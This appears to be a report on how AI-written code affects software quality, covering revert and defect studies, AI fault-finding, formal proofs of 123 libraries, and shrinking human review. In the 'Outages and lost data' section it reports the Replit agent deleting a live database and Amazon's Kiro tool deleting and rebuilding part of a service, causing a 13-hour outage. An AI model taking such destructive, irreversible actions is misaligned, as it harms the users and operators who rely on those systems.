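At He and colleagues' company, the share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise as AI took over writing the code. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix soon after an AI-written change than to open a new feature. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But a fault that few users run into can stay in a program for years without anyone reverting the change that caused it, and the study had no data on defects or outages.

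A steady fault rate per change also means more faults in total when developers make more changes, as in the Linux kernel, where reverts per developer rose by a factor of about 1.4. Bug fixes rose by a factor of 2.6, more than changes overall, but the researchers could not tell whether the fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code.

Studies of open-source projects are less reassuring. An earlier study by He and other colleagues compared projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, with similar projects that did not. The adopters wrote far more code for a month or two, and then the gain faded. Warnings from automatic code checkers rose by about 30 percent and code complexity by about 41 percent, and both stayed high. Lehman's law, that complexity grows unless somebody works to reduce it, would predict this if AI makes adding code easier than tidying it.

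GitClear, a company that sells code-analysis tools, examined 211 million changed lines of code. Copied lines rose from 8.3 percent of changes in 2021 to 12.3 percent in 2024, while moved lines, a sign that programmers are reorganising code, fell from about 25 percent to under 10. Duplicates matter because a programmer who fixes a fault in one copy can easily miss the others. GitClear did not know which lines AI had written, so the main evidence that AI caused these changes is their timing.

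A maintenance experiment by Borg and colleagues found no such harm. Some programmers added a feature to a small web application with AI, and others did so without it. Different programmers then extended the code without AI. They took about as long and produced code of similar quality whether or not the earlier programmers had used AI. The trial had 151 participants, most of them professionals, and random assignment makes it stronger evidence of cause than GitClear's trend. But the participants worked on one small program for a short time, and complexity does the most harm in large programs after years of changes.

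Faults affect users only when they reach a running service. Google's 2025 DORA survey of software teams found that teams that used AI more delivered software faster but had more failed releases and urgent repairs. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of this research, cites records from Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring programmers' work. Among the 22,000 developers in its panel, individual output rose, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request grew several times faster. These are correlations, and teams that release more often may also take more risks. Still, incidents are closer to what users experience than reverts are, so I give the Faros figures some weight despite their source.

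### Outages and lost data

Companies rarely publish the cause of an outage in enough detail to show whether AI wrote the faulty change. The Replit agent's deletion of a live database is one of the best-documented cases, because the user published the agent's messages and Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion. The agent was able to make this error because Replit had given it access to the live database. Replit then separated test databases from live ones.

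In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that one of Amazon's cloud services had gone down for 13 hours the previous December, after engineers let Kiro, the company's AI coding tool, make changes and it deleted and rebuilt part of the system. Amazon blamed an employee's overly broad permissions and said that any tool could have caused the same problem. The permissions and the AI tool may both have contributed, since a person with the same permissions could have deleted the same part of the system but might have recognized that doing so was a mistake.

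Two cases are not enough to estimate how often AI-made changes cause outages. Researchers would also need to know how many AI-made changes caused no trouble, and have the same figures for changes made by people.

### Finding faults that people missed

AI is also unusually good at finding old faults. In April 2026 Mozilla released a version of its Firefox browser that fixed 271 security flaws found by a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The same model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Axiom describes a flaw in Orchard, part of the cryptocurrency Zcash, that went undetected through four years of testing and audits until a security researcher used an Anthropic model to review the code.

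Many of these discoveries build on fuzzing, in which a program feeds another program huge numbers of unusual inputs and watches for crashes. Somebody first has to write a harness, a small program that passes the inputs to the code under test. FuzzingBrain (2026) describes an AI system that wrote 472 harnesses for Google's Chromium browser and related software in two weeks and reported 30 vulnerabilities. The developers had acknowledged 16 of them by publication.

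Logic bugs are harder to find this way because the program breaks one of its own rules without crashing, for example by letting a customer collect the same refund twice. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested four ways of using language models to look for them, and the simplest worked best.

AI could reduce the time it takes to find rare faults. Butler and Finelli calculated that finding a program's last few faults would take hundreds of thousands of years, because testers had to wait for a rare input to trigger each one. A model that reads the code can notice a missing check without waiting for the dangerous input, even if that input arrives only once in 5,000 years. But nobody knows how many faults remain after such a search, so it cannot by itself show that a program meets a required failure rate.

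Attackers can use the same models to find faults. A fault that an AI finds becomes more dangerous until users install the fix. Finding faults with AI therefore makes software safer only if developers repair them and users update before attackers find them.

### What a proof covers

A formal proof can rule out a whole class of faults. A person or an AI writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do, and then a proof that the program meets it on every input. A proof checker, which is a fairly small program, accepts the proof only if each step follows from the ones before. A language model can make any number of mistakes while searching for the proof without compromising it, because the checker rejects the bad attempts.

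A program can search a sorted list by looking at the middle item, discarding the half that can't contain the answer, and repeating. The obvious formula for the midpoint of two positions, *low* and *high*, is (*low* + *high*) ÷ 2. But in many programs a whole number can't exceed 2,147,483,647, and a larger sum wraps round to a negative number. So with more than about a billion items, the program can try to read a position that doesn't exist.

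In 2006 the programmer Joshua Bloch reported that the binary search he had written for Java's standard library had contained an integer overflow bug for about nine years. The version in a well-known textbook had the same bug, even though its author had proved it correct. The proof assumed that integers could be arbitrarily large.

A safer formula is *low* + (*high* − *low*) ÷ 2, rounding down. A three-step proof shows that if 0 ≤ *low* ≤ *high* ≤ 2,147,483,647, no step of the calculation goes over the limit, and the result lies between *low* and *high*.

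1. *High* − *low* is at least 0 and at most *high*, so it is within the limit.
2. Half of that, rounded down, lies between 0 and *high* − *low*.
3. Adding *low* gives a number between *low* and *high*.

This covers about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ pairs of positions. Testing them all at a billion a second would take 73 years.

The theorem still leaves a lot out. It doesn't require the result to be anywhere near the middle, so a program that always returned *low* would satisfy it, even though a search using that program might need a billion steps to find an item instead of about 30. It also applies only when callers supply the positions in the right order and range. If another program passes 2,000,000,000 as *low* and −2,000,000,000 as *high*, the subtraction goes past the limit. The proof also assumes that the hardware works as described, but processors with the Meltdown flaw leaked the kernel's memory even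 though they calculated every sum correctly.

A recent test of a verified program found faults in such gaps. kirancodes.me describes having Claude attack a file-compression library that had a proof of correctness in Lean, a language for writing and checking proofs. The theorems were hidden so that Claude would not give up early. According to results quoted by jmason.ie (2026), 105 million runs found no memory errors in the library's own code, but they did find two bugs outside the proofs. One, which no specification covered, let an attacker make the program unavailable. The other was in the runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program depends on.

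### Proofs for 123 libraries

Until recently, few organisations could afford proofs of real programs. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating system kernel. Its proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, or about 23 lines for each of the kernel's 8,700 lines of code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025).

In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem announced proofs for 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) also reports that the work exposed bugs that had gone undetected for years.

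The team started from existing fuzzing harnesses. A harness passes an input to a library and counts a crash as a failure, so it is already almost a specification. The team turned each harness into a theorem that the program ends normally on every input of up to 64 megabytes, and Claude wrote the proof. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports 239 proved harnesses. When a theorem was false because the library had a bug, Claude could write a fix and then prove the theorem for the corrected version.

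OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines. A typical program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. No person could read them, but only the proof checker has to. The proofs cover the compiled program, which is what the processor runs, so a compiler bug can't undermine them.

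The comparison with seL4 overstates the progress somewhat. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires, whereas most of the new theorems show only that a program doesn't crash. A library for reading dates could satisfy such a theorem even if it always returned 1 January 1970. Claude proved stronger results in a few cases where a suitable specification already existed. For example, it proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code, which compresses data, follows the published standard.

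The proofs also leave out programs that do several things at once, libraries loaded while a program is running, and misbehaving hardware. They describe RISC-V processors, while most servers and personal computers use x86 chips, which are harder to describe mathematically. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the companies believe is the first published proof of this kind for a complete x86 program running on Linux. These restrictions are likely to shrink, since they come from missing mathematical descriptions that only have to be written once.

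### Can checking keep pace with writing?

Human review has not kept pace with the number of pull requests. At He and colleagues' company, pull requests rose 3.1-fold but reviewers only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, so the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 percent. Meanwhile, AI reviewers' coverage rose from 19 to 84 percent.

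The same thing is happening at AI companies. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36 percent as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had written on all changes in early 2024. The figure for changes with no trace of AI was 46 percent, so reviewers are paying less attention to both kinds of change.

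AI review is much better than no review, but a reviewer and a writer built on similar models may overlook the same cases, as Knight and Leveson's students did. A proof checker avoids this problem because it applies fixed rules rather than judging whether code looks right.

The slow part of proving software correct is now deciding what to prove. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss an engineer at Anthropic who asked Claude Opus 5.5 to describe a code base formally and got 16 bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They work at Runtime Verification, a company that sells formal checks, and they welcome the result but point out that it doesn't show the code is correct. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, adds that people still have to check the definitions and the description of the machine. He wants engineers to name the properties they have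 proved instead of calling software "formally verified".

Many useful specifications can be reused, more than Brooks assumed when he predicted that specification would be the hard part. Every program should avoid crashing, and published standards describe file formats, encryption and network protocols exactly. Programs that follow such standards could soon become much more dependable. Payroll systems and customer service software depend on rules that somebody at the company has to work out, so proofs will probably help them less.

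AI could also help with specifications, for example by writing a draft and showing the customer surprising cases it allows. The customer still has to spot mistakes. This is quicker than reading the code, but it is easy to approve a plausible draft without thinking.

### Who pays

The company that He and colleagues studied was spending $856 a month per developer on one AI coding tool by April 2026, up from $42 the previous July. Firms pay this much because they get more code immediately. The benefit of checking that code is less visible to them, and users bear much of the harm when firms skip the checking, just as they do when programs are slow.

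Open-source projects have the opposite problem, because outsiders can create work for volunteers with almost no effort. In January 2026 the developers of curl, a program that very many devices use to transfer data, stopped paying rewards for reports of security flaws after receiving a flood of worthless AI-written reports. Developers also need time to confirm good reports and fix the flaws. FuzzingBrain caught 14 false alarms in its own audit of existing harnesses, so the projects' developers did not have to check them.

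Anthropic and Theorem produced the proofs for the 123 libraries, so their maintainers got the results free. But a proof about a compiled program applies only to that exact version. Whenever a library changes, someone has to adapt the proof and rerun the checker, or users of the new version lose the guarantee.
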